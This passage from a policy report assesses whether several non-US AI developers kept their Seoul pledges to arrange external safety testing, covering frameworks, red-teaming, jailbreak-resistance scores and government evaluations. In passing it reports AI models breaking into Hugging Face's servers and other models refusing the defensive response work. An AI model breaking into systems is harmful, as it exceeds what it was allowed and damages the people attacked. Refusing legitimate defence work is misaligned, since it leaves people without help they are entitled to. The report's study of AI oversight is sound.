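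METR's list only indexes documents, so it doesn't show whether Samsung's models were tested externally. The Korean institute's record adds little, because the ministry cited no published result for a Samsung model and any private test by the institute would have come after the model's release. The verdict for Samsung is "cannot be told", based on less evidence than the verdicts for the other three companies.

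### G42's thresholds

G42 presented its framework at the Paris summit in February 2025, in time for the deadline. It wrote the framework with help from METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Of the four companies, G42 follows the Seoul model most closely. It defines dangerous capabilities, checks whether its models are approaching them and adds protections if they are.

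G42's framework has thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. According to the text METR quotes, a model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon, for instance by giving detailed advice or automating laboratory processes, or if it could help design new biological weapons that could do substantially more damage. The cyber threshold is vaguer. G42's short description refers to capabilities that could "facilitate cybersecurity threats", while its website mentions enabling automated cyberattacks. The company may later add thresholds for autonomous operation and advanced manipulation.

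G42 has four levels of protection against misuse of a model and four against theft of its weights. Red-teaming appears at the third level against misuse, along with gradual release, and at the second level against theft. G42's website summary does not require outsiders to do the red-teaming at either level.

The procedure for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold matters more for outside testing. It works in three steps:

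1. G42 runs preliminary tests on public benchmarks and on benchmarks of its own.
2. If its model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model, and an evaluation has placed that other model definitively below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too.
3. If the preliminary tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, G42 studies the model in more depth.

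This is a reasonable way for a company behind the leaders to save effort, because if a stronger model cannot help a novice build a weapon, a weaker one probably can't either. But it also means G42 can clear a model that no outsider has examined, based on someone else's test of a different model. That other model's developer may have run the test itself.

Benchmarks can also miss specialised skills. A model trained heavily on medical or biological material might score modestly overall and still be unusually good at one dangerous task. G42 compares models on benchmarks relevant to the hazard, which limits this problem only if good benchmarks exist. It acknowledges that there has been less research on evaluating biological design tools, which are AI systems that help design biological molecules, and promises to develop new measures for them.

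The shortcut should become less useful as the leading models improve. METR notes that OpenAI found early versions of its deep research system were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Scoring below a model like that no longer shows that a weaker model is safe. G42 would have to compare its models with older or smaller ones, and a strong new G42 model might not score below them.

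### G42's promised reviews

When G42 launched its framework, it said it would carry out internal audits, "engage in annual external reviews to ensure compliance" and publish a transparency report. These external compliance reviews need not involve testing any model.

Outside review would be useful at G42 because insiders run the rest of the system. A board of four company officers oversees the framework: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board investigates possible breaches and passes serious ones to G42's executives. Stelling and colleagues scored G42 at 25% on documenting a dedicated executive risk officer. Most of the twelve companies they assessed scored lower, and the median was zero.

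The National (2025) reported that G42 would also draw on external safety specialists for its internal analysis of risks in areas including biology, cybersecurity and autonomous operation. Like Naver's advisers, these specialists would contribute to a company's own assessment, not run a separate test.

G42 published the promised report, its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, in October 2025. In it, the company writes that by signing the Seoul commitments it pledged to adopt best practices including "rigorous internal and external red-teaming". This supports the broad reading of the pledge and makes it hard for G42 to argue later that it never promised to use outside testers.

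The report gives much less detail about what outsiders had done. Eight months after the launch, G42 still wrote about the yearly external audits in the future tense and did not name an auditor. It called third-party red-teaming vital to finding risks early, but it did not name a tester, a model or a result.

G42 also uses the word "independent" for several different things. It calls its review committee an "independent evaluation body" for all the group's companies, but the committee is part of G42's own governance. It says "independent teams" test frontier models but doesn't say whether they come from outside the group. A case study on G42's role in "independent AI evaluation" describes ranking systems that the group built itself. One, from its health company M42, compares medical language models. Another compares models on writing in Arabic, using a scoring method that G42 developed.

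G42 has a similar tool for severe risks, the X-Risks Leaderboard. According to Fast Company Middle East, it measures the dangers of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, using a set of tests from Inception, which is part of G42. A public ranking is better than private testing because outsiders can compare the scores, but G42 is still evaluating itself when it uses the leaderboard on its own models.

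G42 planned to introduce its framework in stages. Its website schedules governance and basic security for the first six months, wider red-teaming for the next six, and external collaboration after the first year. The absence of outside results in October 2025 was therefore consistent with its timetable. By February 2026 the timetable no longer explained the absence, and a company that promised annual reviews would ordinarily have completed its first. Two web searches for a published review found none.

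This does not prove that G42 broke its promise, which was to undergo reviews, not to publish them. But the public can't credit it for a review that nobody outside the company knows about. Even in the least demanding approach that Homewood and colleagues suggest, a company publicly acknowledges that a review took place, and one sentence giving the reviewer's name and the date would be enough to do that.

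On the five questions, G42's position resembles Naver's, though G42 has explained more. Its transparency report emphasises Arabic, medicine and energy and does not claim that G42's models broadly match the leading ones, so the company may have had no frontier AI to test. G42 has not named any outside test for severe risks, so access, timing and use of the results cannot be judged. It earns partial credit for explanation because it has published its thresholds and a progress report. The verdict on testing is "cannot be told". G42's promise of outside reviews remains open, but each year without a named reviewer will make it harder to believe that the company kept it.

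### Cohere's case for concentrating on business risks

Cohere published its framework on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit. The company sells language models mainly to other businesses, so it assesses each harm by its likelihood and severity in the settings where customers use the models (Cohere, 2025).

Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of four example risks, none of which involves biological weapons. It rates both high for the risk that a model summarising job applications might discriminate against some candidates, and medium to high for insecure computer code. It considers the generation of sexual material involving children extremely severe but unlikely in a business, because employers usually control how staff use their systems. For the same reason, it gives malware a low likelihood, but it rates the severity high to very high.

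Cohere is open about its reasons for leaving out the thresholds that other companies use for catastrophic risks. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Research on whether language models will cause catastrophes is immature, and often lacks a clear account of how the harm would happen.
2. Studies of biological risk look at access to information and neglect the other steps an attacker would have to complete. They also fail to compare language models systematically with other sources, such as the internet.
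3. Thresholds that rest on such research are speculative.
4. Businesses already face harms that Cohere can observe and measure.
5. Cohere should therefore base its decisions about safety on those harms.

Cohere's complaint about missing comparisons had some force in early 2025, since a model that repeats what anyone can find in a library adds little danger. But other developers have built comparisons into their policies. According to METR, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Anthropic has run trials to see how much a model helps novices. These methods are imperfect, but they address Cohere's complaint.

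Cohere's conclusion also doesn't follow from its premises. If nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, that is a reason to investigate, and specialist outside testers are among the people best placed to do so. Cohere agrees that better methods are necessary. A company can both measure discrimination in hiring software and let biologists examine its strongest model.

The argument from business settings has a more practical weakness, because the low likelihood ratings for malware depend on employers controlling what their staff do. Cohere concedes that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. Yet the web page where Cohere (2025) announced the framework has since carried a banner for Command A+, described as its most powerful model so far and "available open-source". Someone who downloads an open model can use it without an employer's oversight. Even when businesses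 install its models privately, Cohere often cannot see how customers use them and relies on those customers to monitor use.

Cohere's rule for releasing a model is also unusual. It considers a new version acceptable if its tests show no significant deterioration from the versions it has already launched. The chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. The rule prevents Cohere from knowingly releasing a model that does significantly worse on its safety tests, but it does not address new abilities. A model that refused dangerous chemistry questions as often as its predecessor but understood chemistry far better would pass, even though anyone who got past its refusals would receive much more useful help.

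The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and comparing a new model with the developer's previous one is a weak substitute. METR does not count Cohere among the nine companies with capability thresholds, or among those with conditions for halting development or deployment.

### Who has tested Cohere's models

Cohere describes several kinds of outside testing. Its firmest commitment is to penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. Before every significant model release, an independent company tests the security of the models and of the containers (software packages) in which customers receive them. These tests help protect customers' data, but they mostly assess the system's own security rather than whether someone could use the model to attack others.

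Red-teaming comes closer to what the Seoul text describes. Cohere red-teams its models during development and after launch. This testing "may include" outsiders such as NIST, the American standards agency, and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, but the wording doesn't oblige Cohere to use either. The framework doesn't link these organisations to a particular model or result.

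In October 2026, Alice's *Strengthening Model Safety with Advanced, Multilingual Red Teaming* (2026) added another outside tester, describing how the safety company Alice red-teamed Cohere's models in many languages and supplied data on current threats. Alice reports that this cut the time to mitigation by 38% and accelerated releases in more than 100 languages. Alice published the account on its own website to advertise its service, but inventing a named customer would risk its reputation, so the account is fairly good evidence that Cohere arranged outside red-teaming. Faster mitigation doesn't show how dangerous the models are, and the multilingual testing may have concerned hate speech or fraud rather than weapons.

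Cohere helps its customers, who are also outsiders, run additional tests before they launch products that use its models. A bank or government department may test very thoroughly, but customers look for the risks to their own business and have little reason to publish what they find. Cohere also pays for reports of security flaws and gives some researchers subsidised access to its models. These offers make outside scrutiny easier but do not ensure that anyone looks for severe risks.

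Cohere says it cooperates with AI safety institutes internationally, for example by submitting its public models to benchmarks and red-teaming exercises. The word "public" implies that these models have already been released. The framework names an American agency but not Canada's AI safety institute, which would be the natural tester given the Seoul text's references to home governments.

In August 2026 the Korean science ministry told Money Today that Canada was among several countries that had not published any government evaluation of a commercial model. The ministry was defending its own record, so its claim about other countries deserves some caution. If the ministry is right, the Canadian institute had not published a test of a Cohere model by then, although it could have tested one privately.

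Cohere did let outsiders comment on the framework itself, and thanks researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, two organisations that study technology and society, for reviewing it. Under paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to explain such involvement. Cohere does not report what the reviewers thought of its decision to leave out catastrophic risks.

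The verdict on Cohere is "cannot be told", though it comes closest of the four to "partly kept". By Alice's account, Cohere arranged outside red-teaming, and it has told the public something about who might do such work. But the available evidence does not show that the testers looked for severe risks, finished before a release and influenced the release decision. It is also uncertain whether Cohere has had a frontier model, since calling Command A+ its most powerful model compares it only with Cohere's earlier ones. However, the Seoul definition of a frontier model does not limit Cohere's older promise to the White House, so Cohere cannot use that definition to justify not testing Command A+.

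## Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute

Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) both release open-weight models. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline for publishing a safety framework, METR still listed both among the signatories without one. This report rates Mistral's pledge "partly kept" because the company arranged outside red-teaming of one model in October 2026. It rates TII's pledge "cannot be told".

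### Mistral's silence before October 2026

The *Mistral Transparency Report*, by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, examined what Mistral had disclosed about Medium 3, a model from May 2025. It found no published evaluation of the model's risks, no named outsider who had tested it before release, no information on contractors hired to assess risks, and no risk thresholds. Mistral scored zero on both items about outside testers. It could have earned both points by stating that there were none, an answer that paragraph VIII of the Seoul text allows with the phrase "if at all."

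Mistral released its next flagship, Large 3, in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found "no public mention" of external safety testing before that release. It also found no public bug bounty and urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral was one of four companies that did not answer the Institute's survey.

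There is little other documentation for Large 3. The European Open Source AI Index, which records the openness of AI models, found downloadable weights but no paper, preprint or datasheet. It describes the model card as mostly information on running the model, but the accompanying link leads to a card for a MiniMax model, so the description may be a mistake.

Mistral has neither claimed nor denied commissioning external tests for Medium 3 or Large 3, whereas Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned none before releasing its model. There is some evidence that Mistral works with outside testers without advertising it. In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two Mistral models were 60 times more prone than OpenAI's to generate content about child sexual exploitation. A Mistral spokesperson replied that red-teaming for such material was essential and that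 the company was "partnering with Thorn", a child-safety non-profit, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. Child safety is not the kind of severe risk the Seoul text addresses. But the Stanford researchers found no outside tester named for a model that Mistral released that same month, so a gap in a model's documents doesn't prove that no outsider was involved.

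Mistral may also have an unpublished safety framework. It signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most capable models to adopt one. Under the Code, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when this is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. European regulators might therefore hold a document that names outside testers. That would be a good sign about Mistral's safety work, but it would not fulfill the company's Seoul pledge to publish a framework.

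### The red-teaming of Large 4

Mistral's record improved with Large 4, its largest model so far. On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a public preview through its API and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It wrote that until then it was red-teaming the model with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities". These outside testers would get the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities.

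This is the best public evidence that Mistral has arranged an outside test for a severe risk since it signed in Seoul. The testers also appear to have had deeper access than an ordinary customer, close to the second step on the Future of Life Institute's scale, where the developer turns off the safety filters.

The announcement does not name the testers, so readers cannot ask them what they tried or found. France's AI safety body is an obvious candidate for one of the "state authorities", but Mistral does not say whether it took part.

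The red-teaming started before Mistral released the weights, which was the step it could not undo. Strictly speaking, the tests did not come before deployment, because anyone could use the preview through the API while the red-teaming was still under way, but Mistral could still have withdrawn or changed the preview.

A more serious problem is that the model kept changing. Mistral released the weights on 29 October after three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets feedback on its attempts at tasks. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. Testers who did most of their work in early October would have examined a noticeably weaker model than the one people later downloaded. Mistral could have dealt with this by giving testers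 the final version for a few days, but it isn't known whether it did.

The security firm Orange Cyberdefense got early access to a specialised version of Large 4 for intrusion testing, vulnerability analysis and incident response, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026). This makes the firm a customer rather than a tester, because it is using the model to look for security flaws in its clients' networks, not evaluating whether the model is dangerous. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Orange Cyberdefense does intend to test the model in depth, but the firm announced this only after the weights were released.

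Outside testing for cyber risk matters a great deal for this model. Mistral advertises an 82% score, the highest of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it. It says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. Mistral is right that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, but attackers also need to reproduce vulnerabilities and don't have to patch them.

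Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4*, which draws on Mistral's release announcement, gives the model's refusal rate for malicious requests as 96.6%. That figure describes the model as Mistral shipped it, not a copy retrained by an attacker. Outside red-teamers with reduced moderation could have helped to assess such a copy, but press coverage of the release reports no findings from them.

### Whether Mistral's models were frontier AI

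Mistral describes its mission as making "frontier AI open to all" and lists frontier models among its products. It presented Medium 3 as "frontier-class", particularly for professional use, and said the model came close to much larger competitors in coding and science.

Mistral's claims for Large 4 are more careful. The company calls the model competitive with the strongest open models and says it beats leading closed models in some areas, such as locating objects in images, but does not claim that it matches the best models in general. Independent results also suggest that it trails the best models. Nolan reports that closed models remain ahead overall, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the coding test where Large 4 scored 41%. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, rated the preview roughly level with GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, neither of which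 is its maker's strongest model.

Large 4 is not frontier AI on a strict reading of the Seoul definition. But Mistral sells "frontier models", so it is badly placed to argue that a pledge about frontier models does not apply to it. Medium 3 counts because of Mistral's own label. Large 4 is a closer call, but it should count too, because Mistral announced it under the heading "Frontier performance".

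Large 4 also illustrates a weakness in the definition, which measures general ability. A model can be far behind the leaders overall and still be among the most useful to a hacker. Mistral says Large 4 ranks among the top five in the world on Artificial Analysis's index of cyber skills.

### Can open release replace arranged testing?

Mistral answered the July 2026 index by telling Axios that the Institute's approach penalises open-source efforts. Its statement contains the outline of a broader argument, which runs roughly as follows:

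1. Anyone can scrutinise an open-weight model, including critics whom no developer would invite.
2. Businesses that run such a model can build in the safety controls their own setting requires.
3. With closed models, a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else.
4. Open release is therefore a better check on AI than tests that developers arrange for themselves.

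Mistral's leaders are also impatient with the wider debate about severe risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that in September 2026 the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American discussion of AI safety a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said Mistral would not slow down. The Future of Life Institute complains that Mistral's leadership consistently downplays the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismisses them. The Institute is not neutral, since it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, but Mensch's remarks fit its description.

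Open models have considerable advantages, but these have no bearing on whether outsiders should test a model before its release. When OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models. These refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai. Open weights also protect customers from suddenly losing access, as users of two Anthropic models did in June 2026 when an American export-control order forced the company to suspend the models.

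The first step of the argument is partly true. Besides Enkrypt AI, researchers at Stanford have tested Mistral's models with HELM Safety, a set of five public tests. The Institute's index gives Large 3 an average of 0.67 out of 1, the lowest among the eight developers with a score. For resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), Large 3 scored 0.47 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.99.

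This is useful public knowledge, and Mistral did not have to arrange any of it. But the same researchers also ran these tests on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since standard benchmarks do not use the deeper access that open weights allow. Mistral would have a stronger case if it could point to outsiders who had used the weights of Large 3 to look for dangerous abilities.

MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives an older Mistral model an overall rating of "Very Good" on a French-language safety benchmark that covers hazards including weapons of mass destruction. The rating applies to the model combined with a filter on its answers, but anyone who runs the downloaded model can leave the filter out.

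The second step works for honest businesses such as banks, which have strong reasons to add controls when they install Large 4, but a criminal group has no reason to add them.

Timing is the hardest problem for the argument, as it is for any uninvited test. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant this as a selling point, and for a hospital or a manufacturer it is one. It is also a reason not to rely on tests done after release. If a university group discovered in December that Large 4 gives real help with attacks on power grids, Mistral could warn people and improve its next model, but it could not withdraw the released weights. A closed developer could restrict access within hours. Open release therefore makes testing beforehand more important.

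Mistral's worry about concentrated power is serious, and outside tests could help with it because they take some of the judgement about safety away from the developer. They do not require a model to stay closed. Mistral showed this with Large 4 when it withheld the weights for about three weeks while outsiders red-teamed the model, then released them.

The defence also does not apply to all of Mistral's models. Mistral sold Medium 3 through its API and cloud platforms, and its terms of service describe model weights as "highly confidential". Outsiders could query Medium 3 but could not examine its weights, so any need for Mistral to arrange testing was the same as for OpenAI or Anthropic.

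### The verdict on Mistral

| Question | Medium 3 and Large 3 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Was it frontier AI? | Medium 3: yes, by Mistral's own label; Large 3: unclear | Yes, by Mistral's own wording; no, on a strict comparison |
| Did outsiders test it for severe risks? | No arranged test on record | Yes, for cyber risks |
| Did Mistral arrange the test? | Unknown | Yes |
| Did the test come before release, and did Mistral use the results? | Unknown | Began before the weights came out but after the preview opened; use of results unknown |
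| Did Mistral explain this publicly? | No | In part: the kinds of tester and the general subject, but no names |

The "partly kept" verdict depends on Large 4, and the only evidence that it was externally tested is a company announcement that names no testers. Still, the announcement makes a specific claim about work with governments and security firms, who would know if it were false. Under the strict definition of frontier AI, the verdict would be "cannot be told". Mistral could settle much of the doubt by naming the authorities and describing one change it made in response to their findings.

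### The Technology Innovation Institute

Far less is known about TII, which develops the Falcon models. TII has not published a safety framework, which breaks a separate promise from the one on testing. The framework is also where TII would most likely have explained what part outsiders play in testing.

A test by the home government is clearly external for a private company such as Mistral. TII, however, is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. If an Emirati state body tested a Falcon model, one part of the state would be checking the work of another. The Seoul text contains no exception for state-owned developers, so such a test might formally count as external, but the tester would hardly be independent of the developer. A test by a foreign safety institute or an independent laboratory would be much more convincing.

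It is also uncertain whether any Falcon model released since May 2024 was frontier AI. At the time of the Seoul summit, Infosecurity Magazine described Falcon as one of the biggest large language models, but size is a poor guide to ability. Outperforming other open models of its size would not by itself make a Falcon model frontier AI.

The open-weights defence applies to TII as it does to Mistral, with the same flaw. Four of the five questions have no known answer: whether TII's models are frontier models, whether outsiders tested them, what part TII played in arranging any such tests, and when they took place. On the fifth, TII's public explanation is incomplete at best without a framework. The verdict is "cannot be told", on even less evidence than for Samsung. The technical reports that accompany Falcon releases are the first place to look for a named outside tester, and finding one who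 tested for severe risks could change the verdict.

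## Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI

Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, is the only one of the nine non-US signatories to have said outright that it commissioned no external testing before releasing a flagship model. The verdict on its pledge is "not kept", although outsiders may have tested a later model, GLM-5.3. There is much less evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI, and the verdict for both is "cannot be told". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the three had published the safety framework it promised.

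### Zhipu's survey answers

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test their most capable public model, before release, for the dangerous capabilities or tendencies each company considered most important. It defined "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the developer. Zhipu answered "no", which let it skip the follow-up questions about testers' access, time and freedom to publish. The answer concerned either GLM-4.6 or GLM-5, both of which Zhipu released after signing the Seoul commitments.

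Zhipu's answer probably means that nobody outside the company tested the model for severe risks at its request before release. Read very literally, the answer could also allow for tests by a firm that Zhipu paid, since payment is a financial tie, but this is much less likely. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both pay outside testers and still answered "yes", so they did not read the question that way. Zhipu could also have mentioned a paid test in the survey's comment box.

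The Institute also asked Seoul signatories about their progress on safety frameworks. Zhipu chose the lowest of the four options, that it had not yet published an official framework. It said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable, but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained.

Some of Zhipu's other answers are more reassuring. It reported that it had rehearsed an emergency response, tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours, and set up round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only chief executive of the nine companies in the index to sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. But Zhipu said its safety team, which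 has at least ten technical staff, works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

Zhipu had a Chinese template to work from, so uncertainty about future AI doesn't explain its missing framework, though such uncertainty is a fair reason to keep a long-term plan private. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published a framework for developers to adopt. According to Zhang and colleagues, it sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk, with detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

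Zhipu has published little about its own tests either. The Institute found no details of any evaluation of GLM-5 for biological or chemical risks. The technical report gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software, but presents it as a measure of skill rather than risk.

### Did outsiders test GLM-5.3?

Zhipu was more cautious with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), said that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese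 lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Zhipu said it had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as training continued. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in attacking software, the score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4%. Zhipu had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so some improvement was intended, but a developer that misjudges how fast a dangerous skill is growing has good reason to seek an outside assessment.

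Accounts differ on whether Zhipu did so:

- Axios reports that Zhipu itself was testing the safeguards and that selected security partners would get access in controlled environments. It doesn't report that the partners were evaluating the model's safety.
- *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two weeks as a safety evaluation "with vetted security partners".
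- *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports "intensive red-teaming trials" involving Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security firms or laboratories, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

The third account is the most detailed, but its results concern other companies' software. The trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including flaws in Android, Windows and macOS. The partners therefore seem to have used GLM-5.3 mainly to look for bugs, much as Orange Cyberdefense used Mistral's model. This work provides some evidence of what an attacker could do with the model, but not of whether the safeguards would stop that attacker or how easily someone could remove them from a downloaded copy.

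The model card doesn't settle the matter, because it lists no outside safety evaluator and includes no safety results. Outside organisations ran some of the benchmarks in the card, including one on software engineering and one on economically useful work, but Zhipu ran the cyber tests itself. Zhipu released the card with the public weights, after its two-week delay had ended, so it could have included any findings from that period.

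It is also unclear how far Zhipu restricted access during the delay. DeepLearning.AI's article lists GLM-5.3 as available through Zhipu's API and through subscriptions starting at $18 a month, although the weights had not been released. Perhaps the security partners had a less restricted version. Meanwhile, Zhipu released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which OpenRouter users had already tried under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. The article mentions no outside safety test of that model.

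### Can a Chinese state assessment count?

Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to register models capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people, and to pass a security assessment before launch. Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments accepts evaluations by home governments, so one could argue that this assessment already is the outside testing Zhipu pledged.

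The assessment under Chinese law comes before launch, and the law has penalties, which the Seoul pledge lacks. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies breaking China's binding rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and can lose their licences. The institute doesn't assume that Western-style voluntary promises work better. It suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer of them partly because they look to regulators for their obligations.

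But the assessment covers the wrong risks, because a model could pass by answering political questions acceptably and still help a novice make a toxin. According to Zhang and colleagues, a provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. The technical standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, covers 31 risks under similar headings.

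Chinese authorities have discussed severe AI risks in official guidance. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, warns about loss of control and about models spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends regular safety testing but is not binding. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among possible dangers, but would require evaluation only for help with cyberattacks. According to the Institute, no national regulation or standard, binding or recommended, explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI.

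Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, see the current assessments as a foundation. They recommend that regulators also require companies to evaluate catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks, which suggests that the assessments do not already cover those risks.

The provider may also do much of the testing itself. The Institute describes GB/T 45654-2025 as the method that providers use to meet their assessment duties. A regulator's review of a company's own results is a useful check, but it is not the same as testing the model. There is also no published result for GLM-5. The Institute's entry on external testing of that model records only that Zhipu answered "no".

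On the five questions, registration earns some credit for timing but none for severe risks or public explanation. If China later added tests for weapons and loss of control and published the main findings, the assessment could count toward the pledge. This would be true even though the law required Zhipu to take part, because the pledge covers companies' actions regardless of their reasons.

The Institute's reviewers criticised Zhipu for relying on government guidance to handle extreme risks, calling this "complete passivity". That is harsh on a company that rehearses emergencies and delayed a release for safety reasons. But Chinese regulators have not yet written rules for these risks, so following official rules does not work as a safety policy here.

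In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies signed safety commitments organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance, promising safety assessments before release and continued red-teaming afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to assess misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies joined. Zhang and colleagues name Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance among the original signatories, but do not say whether Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI signed. The promises they quote do not specify outside testers, so a company could meet them using only its own staff.

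### Tests that Zhipu does not appear to have arranged

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated body, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two high-risk. One of its concerns, which is close to a severe risk, was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the two models, so it isn't clear whether either was Zhipu's.

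This test is better evidence of home-government evaluation than registration, because outsiders tested for a dangerous ability and published a report. It could count as a "yes" on testing for severe risks. But there is no sign that Zhipu commissioned the work, gave the testers access or waited for the results before releasing anything.

The American security firms Semgrep and Graphistry tested GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, soon after its release in June 2026. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that they found it competitive on specific tasks in detecting vulnerabilities and investigating security incidents. These tests measured the model's usefulness for security work, so they don't count as tests for severe risks.

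The most informative test came from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) published the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. CAISI found that:

- the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws
- the safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison
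- the model might resist jailbreaks and hijacking (hidden instructions that take over an AI agent) better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI, which is a reason to read its comparisons with care. However, it reported a finding in Zhipu's favour. It also cautioned that people who run their own copy of an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

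CAISI's assessment meets the requirement to look for severe risks, but it came a month after release, and there is no indication that Zhipu arranged it. Zhipu announced extra safeguards for GLM-5.3 four weeks after NIST published the findings. If the findings prompted the changes, Zhipu was following paragraph I's advice to consider external results, but it is not known to have said that they did.

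In July 2026, a joint test by the American and British governments' institutes found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, never managed to run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, managed it in 20 on average. These results are sometimes used to calm fears about open weights, but they provide little evidence about GLM-5.3, which would need its own test. In Zhipu's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 32.2% for Kimi K3.

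### What is known about MiniMax and 01.AI

MiniMax and 01.AI signed too late to have a framework ready for the Paris summit. In December 2025, ten months after they joined, METR still listed both as signatories without one, so their late signing no longer explains the delay. Neither is among the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, so it has no survey answers from them to compare with Zhipu's.

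MiniMax's technical reports on its models and any investor prospectus are the documents most likely to settle the question. The risks tested for would matter as much as who did the testing, because outside testing of MiniMax's character-based chatbots might well cover sexual content, self-harm or child safety, none of which is a severe risk as this report uses the term.

China's registration rules probably apply to MiniMax's chatbots because they are public services, but registration would leave the same gap as it does for Zhipu. None of the fifteen code-writing models in the Chinese academy's November 2025 study came from MiniMax or 01.AI.

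Whether 01.AI had anything to test under the pledge depends on whether it has trained a frontier model since it signed. If it has moved to building products on other companies' models, it has had nothing to test, and the missing framework is its only clear failure. If it still trains large models, whether those released since it signed count as frontier models depends on how they compared with the leading models at the time.

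### The three verdicts

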